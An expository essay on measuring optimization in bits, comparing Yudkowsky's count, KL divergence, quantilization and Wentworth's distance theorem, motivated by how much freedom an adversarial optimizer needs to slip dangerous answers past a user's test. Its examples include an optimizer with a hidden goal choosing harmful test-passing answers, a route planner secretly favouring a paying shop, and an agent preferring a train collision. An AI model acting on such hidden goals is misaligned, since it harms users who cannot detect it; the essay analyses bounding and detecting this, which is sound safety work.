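# Measuring Optimization in Bits, and What the Count Says About an Adversarial Optimizer

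## What it means to select an outcome

An optimizer is any process that makes some outcomes more likely because they rank higher on some goal. A person repairing a tractor, natural selection and a chess program are all optimizers. We can measure an optimizer's influence on an outcome in bits, where each bit halves the range of possible outcomes. This measure is relevant to the practical question of how much harm an optimizer whose goals may differ from its users' could do with only one bit of freedom in choosing an answer.

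The idea of counting optimization in bits goes back at least to *Measuring Optimization Power* by Yudkowsky (2008), who wanted a general measure of intelligence. Fischer (2024) later raised a concern about harm in *How to safely use an optimizer*. He imagines a powerful system whose answers score well on whatever objective the user supplies, and points out that the system may also have chosen those answers for some other purpose. An adversarial optimizer is one that may use any freedom it has in choosing an answer to pursue a goal its user does not share. An obvious precaution is to leave it very little freedom, and in the replies to Fischer's post a reader asked, "What could one bit do?" The answer depends on what the bit counts, and writers on the subject have at least four ways of counting, which can give different numbers for the same act.

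### Bits as halvings

A box has 16 slots, and a marble is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, and the marble comes to rest in one of the 4 slots on the lower side, again with equal chances. The number of possibilities has halved twice, from 16 to 8 to 4, which is two bits.

The bit comes from communication engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. When all the messages are equally likely, he measured the information in the selection by the logarithm of the size of the set. With base 2 the units are bits, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states. Shannon argued for the logarithm partly on intuition, since two punched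 cards should hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible states for the pair is the square of the number for a single card.

Optimization needs the same logarithm applied to probabilities, since outcomes are rarely all equally likely. If a set of outcomes had probability p to begin with, then confining the result to that set takes

log₂(1/p) bits.

A probability of one quarter gives 2 bits, one in a million gives about 20, and one in a trillion about 40. The number of bits need not be whole. Three tosses of a fair coin produce at least one head with probability 7/8, so a process that guarantees at least one head supplies only about 0.19 bits. A process that guarantees three heads supplies 3 bits.

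Each bit of selection halves the probability of the set of outcomes selected, so the bits from successive narrowings add. A process that cuts the possibilities to a quarter of their probability, and then to an eighth of what remains, has supplied 2 + 3 = 5 bits and left 1/32 of the original probability.

### Probability of what, and better by whose lights

The probability p depends on the starting distribution, and so does the number of bits. Suppose the marble's box had started at a slight tilt, so that the marble already had an even chance of being in the 4 lower slots. Turning the box on its side would then count as one bit instead of two, even though the movement is the same.

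Every count that starts from probabilities needs a reference distribution, meaning the probabilities that outcomes would have without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) offers two readings of it: what one would expect if nobody acted, or what one would expect after some default action. The choice of reference can give very different counts, as in a computer game that reads a long series of inputs, each of them a key pressed or not pressed. If the reference is a player hitting keys at random, any particular series of n inputs has probability 1/2^n, and selecting it takes n bits. If the reference is a player who has left the room, any series with a key press in it has probability zero, and no finite number of bits is enough to select it.

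The number of bits credited to an optimizer depends on the reference the observer chooses to measure against. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, describes a rocket on a distant planet, programmed to carry samples back to Earth. If the reference spreads the samples evenly over the whole volume of space containing both planets, their arrival on Earth is extremely improbable. An observer who also takes into account where the rocket starts and how much energy its fuel releases will find the arrival less surprising and credit the rocket with fewer bits. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose the reference.

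Some readers of MacDermott's post thought this was a serious defect. One objected that the better you understand how an optimizer works, the less optimized its results must look on this measure, because you expected them. Another replied that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, so knowledge of the optimizer doesn't affect it. That reply seems right, but it doesn't address another complaint from the same discussion, that specifying the world without the optimizer is most of the work. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, for example. A reference distribution that reflects this already contains a theory of what makes tasks easy or hard, which is close to what the measure was supposed to provide.

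The complaint has less force when the outcomes are answers to a question and the user can name a concrete source of unoptimized answers to compare them with, such as a random generator. The user still has to choose that source, and a different choice will give a different number.

Some counts also need a preference order, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Any two outcomes must be comparable, though they can tie, and the comparisons must be consistent (if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C). If the goal is to get as many heads as possible in three coin tosses, the eight possible sequences fall into four ranks, with three sequences tied at two heads and three tied at one. The order doesn't show how much better one rank is than the next.

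The order also doesn't have to be anyone's preference. In Altair's other example, space probes land all over a cratered planet and roll downhill. We can rank the places they might end up by height, with lower counted as better, even though a crater has no preferences. With an adversarial optimizer, we need to distinguish at least two orders, the user's and the optimizer's own, because an outcome can rank in the middle of one and at the top of the other.

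### A million acceptable answers, sixteen of them dangerous

Suppose a user asks a question whose answer is a string of 20 binary digits. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such strings, and all of them pass the user's test. Sixteen are dangerous because using one would serve a goal of the optimizer's at the user's expense. The user cannot tell which sixteen. The reference distribution gives every string the same probability.

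The base rate is the probability of a dangerous answer under the reference distribution. Here it is 16 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 65,536, roughly 0.0015%. A user who picked a string at random and acted on it would almost certainly be safe. An adversarial optimizer that can identify the sixteen dangerous strings and return any string will return a dangerous one every time. Both answers pass the test, so the user can't use it to tell them apart.

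In the cases between these two, the optimizer has only some freedom. Suppose each bit of selection lets it discard half of the remaining strings, it always discards harmless ones, and a random draw from the rest then determines the answer.

| Bits of selection | Strings left | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 1 in 256 |
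| 12 | 256 | 1 in 16 |
| 15 | 32 | 1 in 2 |
| 16 | 16 | certain |

Each bit of selection doubles the probability that a string is dangerous until, at 16 bits, only dangerous strings remain. It takes 16 bits because one string in 65,536 is dangerous, and log₂ 65,536 = 16. Four more bits would let the optimizer select one particular string from the 16 dangerous ones, for a total of 20 bits, the number needed to select any single string.

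On this reading, the answer to the opening question is reassuring, because one bit raises the chance of a dangerous answer from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 32,768, which most users could accept. This depends on the example's assumptions that a bit means a halving of this kind, that dangerous answers are rare, and that the user asks only once. The table also gives only the chance of a dangerous answer, not how bad it would be.

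### Three things a user may want to know

People may mean different things when they ask how much optimizing went into an answer, and they can easily switch between those meanings without noticing.

How impressive a result is, in the sense of how hard it would be to do as well by luck, depends on whose preference order ranks it. The user in the example ranks all the strings equally, so by the user's order no answer is impressive, including the dangerous ones. By the optimizer's order, a random pick has a 1-in-65,536 chance of doing as well as a dangerous string. Yudkowsky distinguishes optimization power from human admiration because people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even when a random process would be very unlikely to produce them. People also tend to credit a chess computer like Deep Blue only once, for the writing of the program, although the machine has to search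 for good moves in every game.

People may also want to know how far the optimizer moved the world from where it would have been. A program that answers every question with twenty zeros has moved it a long way, because it raises the chance of that string from less than one in a million to certainty. But the program isn't impressive, and if twenty zeros is one of the harmless strings, it isn't dangerous either.

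A user who distrusts the optimizer also worries about how much room it had to pursue a second aim while still giving an acceptable answer. The answer it returned is weak evidence of this. An optimizer free to return any of the million strings has just as much room when it returns a harmless one as when it returns a dangerous one. If the user had instead drawn two strings at random and allowed only those, the optimizer would have had very little room whichever it returned.

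The four ways of counting attach to these concerns in different ways:

- Yudkowsky's count takes the probability, under the reference distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and turns that probability into bits.
- The KL divergence, a standard quantity in information theory, is the average, over the optimizer's outcomes, of the log of how much likelier each outcome became.
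- The worst-case ratio is the largest factor by which the optimizer raises the probability of any outcome, and it is what Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), keeps within 1/q by picking at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, as Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*
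- The remaining count, which applies Shannon's logarithm to the situation in Fischer's post, is the log of the number of acceptable answers among which the optimizer can actually choose.

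## Counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved

Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome that has already happened, using the optimizer's preference order and the reference distribution:

score of outcome x = log₂(1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x))

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, with no ties. A random draw would match or beat the second best 2 times in 8, so an optimizer that achieves the second best scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

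The probability in the formula has to include the better outcomes as well as the one achieved. Each of the eight outcomes has probability 1/8, so counting only the one achieved would give 3 bits to the worst as well as to the best. It would also fail where outcomes vary continuously, a problem that came up in the discussion of Altair's draft introduction to optimization. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and higher ones better, the probability of getting exactly 0.75 is zero, which would mean infinitely many bits. The probability of getting 0.75 or more is 1/4, which gives 2 bits.

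When an action can lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages their scores. An even chance of the best or the fourth best of the eight outcomes scores 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. A purely random draw from the eight averages about 1.1 bits rather than zero, so a single result that scores one bit is about what luck would produce.

### Recognizing optimizers and predicting them

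Yudkowsky wanted to use the measure to recognize optimization from its results and to predict which outcomes a capable mind will steer toward. He had sketched both uses in an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008). A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle as good. The Corolla isn't the best possible car, but a result that rare still needs an explanation. As for prediction, someone who plays chess against Deep Blue can't foresee its moves but can be fairly sure that it will win.

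Inferring an optimizer from a rare result requires Bayesian reasoning. *Measuring Optimization Power* says that the number of bits measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, so a high score is strong evidence of one. A reader objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the outcome would be with an optimizer. If we knew that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against one, even though an outcome that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The reader added that the problem disappears if an optimizer is equally likely to reach any number of bits. The objection seems correct that the score isn't enough by itself, and that we also need an estimate of how capable the suspected optimizer would be.

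Measuring optimization also requires some idea of what the optimizer wants. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and a mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that positing a mind with a certain goal helps only if it shortens the total description of what we observe. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses as the goal takes about 30 bits, which cancels the saving.

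In *Recognizing intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks whether we need to guess the goal at all. He imagines finding a machine full of meshing gears and superconducting cables on an alien planet. It looks designed even to a visitor with no idea what it does, because meshing gears transmit force, which is useful for many different goals. But the visitor is still assuming that goals have some order, for instance that they don't change at random from one moment to the next. If the visitor thought every goal equally likely, however disordered, a heap of dust would look as well designed as the machine.

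### What else could have happened

The score depends on how many worse outcomes were possible. For example, a program that prints the smallest non-negative whole number it can will print 0. If it can print up to ten digits, 0 is the best of 10 billion possible outputs and scores about 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, the same output scores about 66 bits.

A reader named Toby raised a harder case with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). One program has to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Another program has to output ten million digits that form an MP3 of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though the song is much harder to produce than the identical digits, which take only a few lines of code.

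Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. For someone guessing at random, with a tester that returns only yes or no, it would be the harder of the two. Another reader pointed out that graded marks from the tester would make it easy again. Both are right. The score measures the odds against blind guessing, which can differ greatly from the difficulty for a searcher that can use the problem's structure.

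The reference distribution raises a related difficulty. One reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a robot that tidies a room. The owner puts the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. An experiment could settle what would have happened without the robot by setting up the same mess twice and leaving the robot out once.

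But "what would have happened without it" can be a bad reference. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing a good game of Go, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or vanishes. His side is more likely to win if he vanishes. If Shin would win 99 times in 100, Filan's own win scores less than 0.02 bits, though he thought hard about every move. A reader replied that Filan may be failing at the goal of having his side win while optimizing strongly for a different one, such as winning by himself. That may be so, but it is simpler to choose another reference. Measured against random legal moves, his win scores many bits, whether or not Shin is there.

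### Power and effort

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons. One produces the best possible world by the standards of whoever presses it, and the other produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first shows far more optimization power on Yudkowsky's measure.

Yudkowsky had already answered a similar complaint in 2008. A commenter felt that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on the searcher, since a problem that one mind solves easily may be too hard for another. A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes much the same distinction. It describes power as what an outsider can observe of a mind's effect on the world without knowing how the mind works. Effort, which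 people often call "optimization pressure", is closer to the amount of computation used, such as the number of rounds of search times the computation in each round. The vocabulary still isn't settled. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page by a research group that studies the theory of agents, uses "power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with physics.

Yudkowsky wanted efficiency to count toward intelligence, and at first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. He later called this naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the two may not be equally well designed. In fact, the second would be far better designed, because blind guessing gets about 40 bits in a trillion tries (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion) but would need about 10²⁴ tries to get 80.

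The comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) contain another example of the gap between power and effort. One program uses subtraction to find the number that must be added to x to give z. The other finds values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, a problem for which no efficient general method is known. If we choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, both programs get the same score.

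So the score is a poor guide to how sophisticated an optimizer is. This matters less to a user worried about harm, and may be an advantage, because a measure of effort would miss a dangerous act that is as easy as pressing a button.

Effort can still affect the score indirectly. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the measure ignores limits on time and memory, so a program that simply tries everything gets the maximum score. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to the outcome a whole system achieves, including its hardware and the time it has. If the machine is still searching when someone smashes it a year later, it scores zero. The commenter largely accepted this, but noted that the problem's description must then include the limits, or the same algorithm will get one score with ten minutes to run and another with ten years.

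### Rarity and value

The definition Armstrong was discussing counts how many random tries it would take to do as well. He asked what exactly a random try was, which again raises the question of the reference distribution. He also pointed out that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

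One reader thought this was a feature of some problems, not a flaw in the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to get one of these, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of rarity. But Armstrong's point still holds, because nobody can tell from the score alone whether those hundred bits improved the solution much.

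The lack of values causes more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (Bagiński, 2024) compares two agents. One has an even chance of achieving the best outcome or the third best. The other achieves the second best with probability 0.99 and the fourth best with probability 0.01. We can't tell from a preference order alone which agent did better. We can average each agent's scores in bits. With eight equally likely outcomes, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. But then, as Bagiński notes, we are just maximizing expected reward, with bits as the reward. These rewards have little to do with what anyone values. When outcomes are equally likely, the best always scores exactly one bit more than the second best, however large or small the real difference between them.

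The natural fix is to use utilities, which measure how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried this in 2023, and a small example shows the difficulty they faced. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the reference distribution and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A steady action always produces the outcome worth 3, while a gamble produces the outcome worth 4 half the time and the outcome worth 0 otherwise.

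| | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| Steady action | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Gamble | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The gamble has the highest score and the lowest expected utility. It is worse than leaving the result to chance.

The first repair in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst. The score then depends on what share of this extra expected utility, under the reference distribution, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The trouble is that the score depends on which outcome is the worst on the list, even if that outcome can't happen. Add an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million, and the best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's count. (The post describes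 the score as falling toward zero in such a case. The formula moves it the other way, but the objection stands, because an impossible outcome shouldn't matter at all.)

### Six conditions that leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote down what a measure based on utilities should satisfy:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
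2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action scores zero if its expected utility is the same as under the reference distribution.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

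The second and third conditions exist because a utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural unit or zero point. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting, not weird, and above all provide information that expected utility doesn't.

Yudkowsky's count meets conditions 2, 3 and 6. It fails condition 5, as the gamble shows, and condition 4, because a random draw scores 0.72 bits without changing expected utility. It also fails condition 1, because the score jumps when the utility of a slightly worse outcome rises to equal that of the outcome achieved, which adds an outcome to the set of those at least as good.

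They proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility on a new scale. By condition 6, an action's score must be the average of some number attached to each outcome. By condition 5, averages of these numbers must rank all actions exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the original utilities, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. Condition 4 fixes the shift, so that the reference distribution scores zero. What remains is

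score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility under the reference distribution) / scale

where the scale may depend on the reference distribution and the utilities but not on the action. If we use the gap between the best and worst outcomes as the scale, the steady action scores 0.17 and the gamble −0.08. These are sensible numbers, but they aren't bits, and they add nothing to a comparison of expected utilities.

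This doesn't quite rule out a useful measure, because a cleverly chosen scale might reveal something new. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took it as moderately strong evidence that one of the conditions must be dropped.

A reader questioned conditions 4 and 5 with the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, and the reader asked why the robbery should require less optimization. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization, and that succeeding at something difficult but pointless isn't impressive. Both positions are defensible, but they describe different quantities. Conditions 4 and 5 measure how much an action achieved for a goal, while Yudkowsky's count measures how hard it would be to do as well by luck.

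Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the sixth condition. He defined disturbance as how far an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, whatever the goal, and the amount of optimization as the least disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the optimizer's. He measured disturbance by the KL divergence, averaged over the reference distribution rather than over the optimizer's outcomes.

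In the three-outcome example, the steady action changes the probabilities drastically because it rules out two outcomes. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 also give an expected utility of 3, with much less disturbance. The steady action therefore scores only about 0.14 bits, and the rest of its disturbance was wasted. If an action lowers expected utility below the reference, the proposal scores it as minus the least disturbance needed to get back to the reference level, so the gamble scores about −0.02 bits.

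This measure meets the first five conditions, but individual outcomes no longer have their own scores that we can average. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and we flip a fair coin to decide whether to guarantee the better one or do nothing. The better outcome then has a probability of 75%, which scores about 0.21 bits. Doing nothing scores zero, but the guarantee scores infinitely many bits, because this formula counts completely ruling out a possible outcome as an infinite disturbance. The average of those two scores is therefore infinite, not 0.21.

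### A second goal behind a high score

Every score is relative to one goal, and none of these repairs removes that limit, which matters more when the optimizer is adversarial. Suppose a route planner chooses among 1,024 equally likely routes, and 16 of them tie for fastest. Any of the 16 scores 6 bits by the user's preference order. One of them passes a shop whose owner has paid the planner's developer. A planner that breaks ties at random returns that route 1 time in 16, and a planner built to favour the shop returns it every time, but the route scores 6 bits in both cases. A higher score wouldn't rule out favouritism either. If only two routes tied for fastest and one of them passed the shop, either would score 9 bits, and the developer could still have built the planner to pick the one that passes the shop.

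The route past the shop gets the highest possible score from the user, but some conflicts between goals show up in the user's score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. The agent's values match the humans' for three of the settings. The fourth makes two trains collide, and the humans rate it worst while the agent rates it best. If the four settings are equally likely under the reference distribution, the collision scores 2 bits by the agent's order and 0 by the humans', so anyone who checks the humans' score will see that something went wrong.

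The user could instead look for the second goal directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) tests for a goal that the observer can name. It measures how much better the observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it chooses uniformly at random. A mouse that can go only two ways and heads toward the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits per choice. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such measures are unreliable when the agent can't reach the goal, because wandering at random then looks the same as pursuing the cheese.

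A user who already suspects the shop could watch the planner over many trips and check whether it picks the route past the shop more often than 1 time in 16. A single trip provides much less evidence, because each of the 16 fastest routes passes something that somebody might have paid to have on the route.

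## Comparing outcomes with and without the optimizer

Someone who knows nothing about the shop owner's payment can still notice that the planner's routes differ from those random tie-breaking would produce. This comparison requires only the probabilities of outcomes with and without the optimizer, not a preference order. KL divergence measures the difference between the two distributions in bits.

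Let R(x) be the probability of outcome x under the reference distribution, and P(x) its probability with the optimizer at work. Then

D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / R(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The ratio is the factor by which the optimizer changed an outcome's probability, and the average gives most weight to the outcomes that the optimizer produces most often. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the optimizer makes heads come up three times in four. Heads is now 1.5 times as likely, which is worth 0.585 bits, and tails is half as likely, which is worth −1 bit. The divergence is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits, as in the worked example for dit, a software package for information theory. The order matters: if we swap P and R, the same two coins give 0.21 bits.

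When an optimizer only confines the outcome to a set with probability p, each outcome in the set becomes 1/p times as likely, and the divergence is log₂(1/p). Narrowing the marble's position from 16 slots to 4 therefore counts as 2 bits, as before. A random draw from the reference distribution gets zero bits, whereas Yudkowsky's count gives it a positive score. But an optimizer that always produces the worst of eight equally likely outcomes gets 3 bits, the same as one that always produces the best.

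Divergence can be measured without knowing the optimizer's goal, which is an advantage when the goal may be hidden. Compared with a random choice among all 1,024 routes, a planner that picks at random from the 16 fastest has a divergence of 6 bits, and one that always picks the fastest route that passes the shop has 10. Both planners score 6 bits on the user's own goal. The extra 4 bits mean that something other than speed is settling the choice, but they don't prove bribery, since a planner that always returns the alphabetically first of the 16 fastest routes would also get 10.

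To calculate the KL divergence, we need to know the probabilities, and a single outcome doesn't reveal them. Cover's *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* describes KL divergence as a measure of how hard it is to tell two distributions apart. After n independent observations, the chance of mistaking one for the other falls roughly as 2 to the power −nD. Here D is 4 bits per trip compared with random tie-breaking, so an honest planner would pass the shop on five trips in a row about once in a million times. But KL divergence is an average, so it can be low even when the probability of a rare answer has risen a lot.

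One commenter on Wentworth's work, discussed below, doubted that this quantity measures optimization at all. Shifting a bell curve far to one side leaves the outcomes as spread out as before, but the divergence can be huge (about 72 bits for a shift of ten standard deviations). The commenter suggested always using a uniform reference, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. With m possible outcomes, the divergence is then log₂ m minus the entropy of P, where entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. This measures only how concentrated the outcomes have become. That is closer to the ordinary idea of optimization, but a user worried about harm probably wants to count the shift too, because the optimizer may have moved the answers somewhere dangerous.

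### Losing bits over a distance

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, used KL divergence in 2022 to study optimizers that affect things far away from themselves. For example, someone who plans a party acts weeks before it and affects it through a long series of intermediate events. A rock can only "optimize" its own behaviour, in the trivial sense that it does whatever it does. Wentworth proved that the bits of optimization applied to something far away can't exceed the bits applied to the optimizer's direct output.

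Let A be that output, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be successive states of the world between the output and the distant target. Each state depends on the one before it, perhaps with some randomness. The crucial assumption is that only the optimizer differs between the two cases. Given the same A, the probabilities for M₁ are the same whether the optimizer or the reference process produced A. Each later state also has the same probabilities in both cases, given the same state before it.

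Write D(A) for the divergence between the two distributions of A, and similarly for the other variables. The proof takes four steps:

1. The probability of a pair (A, M₁) is the probability of A times the probability of M₁ given A. Logarithms turn products into sums, so D(A, M₁) = D(A) + D(M₁ | A). The last term is the divergence that remains in M₁ once we know A, averaged over the optimizer's outputs. This is the chain rule.
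2. By the assumption, nothing remains once we know A. So D(M₁ | A) = 0, and D(A, M₁) = D(A).
3. We can also split the pair in the other order, which gives D(A, M₁) = D(M₁) + D(A | M₁).
4. KL divergence is never negative, so D(M₁) can't be larger than D(A, M₁), which equals D(A).

The same argument takes us from M₁ to M₂, and so on to the target. In step 4, the average of log(R/P) is at most the log of the average of R/P because the log curve bends downward. The average of R/P is at most 1, so its log is at most zero.

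Suppose an optimizer sends one binary digit through a line of relays, each of which flips the digit one time in ten. The reference is a fair coin and the optimizer always sends a 1, so its output has a divergence of 1 bit. After the first relay, the digit is a 1 with probability 0.9, and the divergence is 0.53 bits. It falls to 0.32 after the second relay and 0.20 after the third. The 0.47 bits lost at the first relay are the term D(A | M₁) from step 3.

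MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives a stronger limit for relays of this kind. If a relay flips the digit with probability δ, the divergence after it is at most (1 − 2δ)² times the divergence before. Here that factor is 64%, so each relay destroys at least 36% of the bits that reach it. A step loses no bits if it is reversible, meaning that each state leads to exactly one later state and no two states lead to the same one.

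A reader asked whether the theorem assumes that nothing else in the world optimizes. Wentworth answered that the theorem counts only what this optimizer contributes. Other optimizers can also act, provided they follow the same rules with and without this optimizer.

Another reader suspected a loophole, in which a small push makes a later process much more effective. A version of the reader's example has 128 equally likely states, numbered 1 to 128, and a later process that merges states 1 to 64 in groups of four and the rest in pairs. Without an optimizer, the result has an entropy of 5.5 bits. If an optimizer first merges all the states in pairs and renumbers them 1 to 64, it applies only 1 bit. But the later process then produces one of 16 equally likely states, so the entropy of the result falls by 1.5 bits, to 4 bits.

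The theorem still holds, because each of those 16 states had a probability of 1/32 without the optimizer and has 1/16 with it, which is a divergence of exactly 1 bit. But the intuition that the bits measure how orderly the world becomes is wrong. The same discussion gave an example of a mismatch in the other direction, in which a program replaces every file with the single character "0" before a second program compresses it. If the files were short English words, this saves a few bytes, but the divergence is infinite because "0" never appeared before.

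### An old result about Markov chains

A commenter recognized Wentworth's theorem as a textbook result about Markov chains, which are processes where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. If we start the same chain from two different distributions, the divergence between the two distributions never grows as the chain runs. The commenter traced this result to the 1991 textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution* (Murray and Salakhutdinov, 2008) cites the same book and reviews the result as already known. Wentworth replied that he had assumed someone had already proved it, but hadn't expected to find it on his own bookshelf.

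Cover uses the same proof to derive a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If a chain settles into a state where all outcomes are equally likely, then a shrinking divergence from that state is the same as rising entropy. If an optimizer achieves only order, we should expect that order to fade, as it does in the commenter's example of a tidy room.

The commenter also questioned whether the theorem extends from chains to general causal networks. Wentworth's diagram had some arrows running back from later layers to earlier ones, which can break the assumption behind step 2. The commenter gave no example, but two relays are enough. Suppose one relay copies the optimizer's digit perfectly and passes it to another, which flips it one time in ten. If we label the noisy digit M₁ and the perfect copy M₂, the divergence is 0.53 bits at M₁ and 1 bit at M₂, so it grows from one layer to the next.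 Step 2 fails because, when the noisy digit is 1, the copy is 1 with probability 0.9 under the reference but with certainty with the optimizer.

Cover treats the same point as an apparent paradox, because the divergence doesn't shrink when a Markov chain is run backwards, even though the reversed chain is also a Markov chain. This happens because the backward probabilities depend on the starting distribution, so they differ between the two cases.

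Wentworth replied that the arrows in a chain can be reversed without changing the probabilities it describes. This is true, but it doesn't repair step 2, which needs the conditional probabilities to be the same with and without the optimizer. Another reader added that reversal isn't generally possible where two arrows meet at one variable. As a fix, the commenter proposed requiring that everything in a later layer come causally after everything in the earlier ones.

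The objection seems right, but it only affects comparisons between intermediate layers. The most important bound compares a distant outcome with the optimizer's direct output, and for that we can ignore the layers. MIT OpenCourseWare states the inequality for any fixed random process that turns one variable into another, so it covers the whole path from output to outcome at once. In the two-relay example, neither digit exceeds the 1 bit the optimizer put in. The path must be fixed, however, so the bound doesn't cover an optimizer that first observes the things it will affect, since what it observes can add to its influence.

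The commenter also questioned, more basically, whether the real world has a fixed network at all. A variable that describes a bacterium may have no clear meaning if the optimizer's actions determine whether the bacterium divides. An optimizer might also change how another agent makes decisions, which changes the probabilities further along the network. The theorem holds again if we treat the other agent's way of deciding as one more variable, but the network may then become too large to write down.

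### Choosing a reference for an agent's outputs

The theorem is valid for any reference distribution for A, and the choice of which to use remains open. One reader tested the theorem's meaning on the earlier example of a computer game that takes 10,000 inputs per second. A player has an hour, or 36 million inputs, and wants something spectacular to happen, such as every character dropping dead at once. If the reference is a player who presses keys at random, the theorem implies that anything the first player can reliably bring about would happen under random play with a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000.

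That number has nearly 11 million zeros after the decimal point, so the limit excludes very little. Another reader pointed out that the limit can be derived without a theorem. Random pressing would produce any given series of inputs the player might choose with exactly that probability, so any outcome that reliably follows from the series would be at least as likely.

The same reader objected that no game presses random keys when the player walks away, and that the divergence from an idle player is infinite, so it sets no limit. References between these two can give almost any divergence. Suppose the player presses 1,000 keys during the hour, always in the same pattern. The divergence from random pressing is 36 million bits. If the reference instead presses each key independently with probability 1 in 10,000, the divergence is about 18,500 bits. The player's behavior is the same in both cases,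 so most of the difference between a useless limit and an informative one comes from the reference.

One suggestion was an "instinctual" player who presses keys without trying to achieve anything. A statistical model that predicts each key press from the previous few might serve. For other optimizers, Wentworth listed candidates such as an untrained neural network or the first outputs that a search procedure tries. He agreed with a reader that explaining where the reference comes from was outside the scope of his work, much as the origin of the probabilities is a separate question in statistical mechanics.

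The question is especially hard for agents because A is the optimizer's output, so it isn't obvious what A would be without an optimizer. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. To measure the friend's skill, you might compare the result with random turns at every junction. But you can't get that comparison from your actual beliefs, because you expect to arrive on time whichever turns the friend takes, even though you can't predict them. To construct the reference, you have to ignore the driver's competence and keep everything else you know about the city, which requires you to know already which part of the world is the driver.

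One response is that people often make such comparisons, as when they judge a friend's driving by imagining a typical person in the same position. This works reasonably well for driving because there are many ordinary drivers to compare the friend with. It is less helpful for a new kind of optimizer that has no ordinary counterpart.

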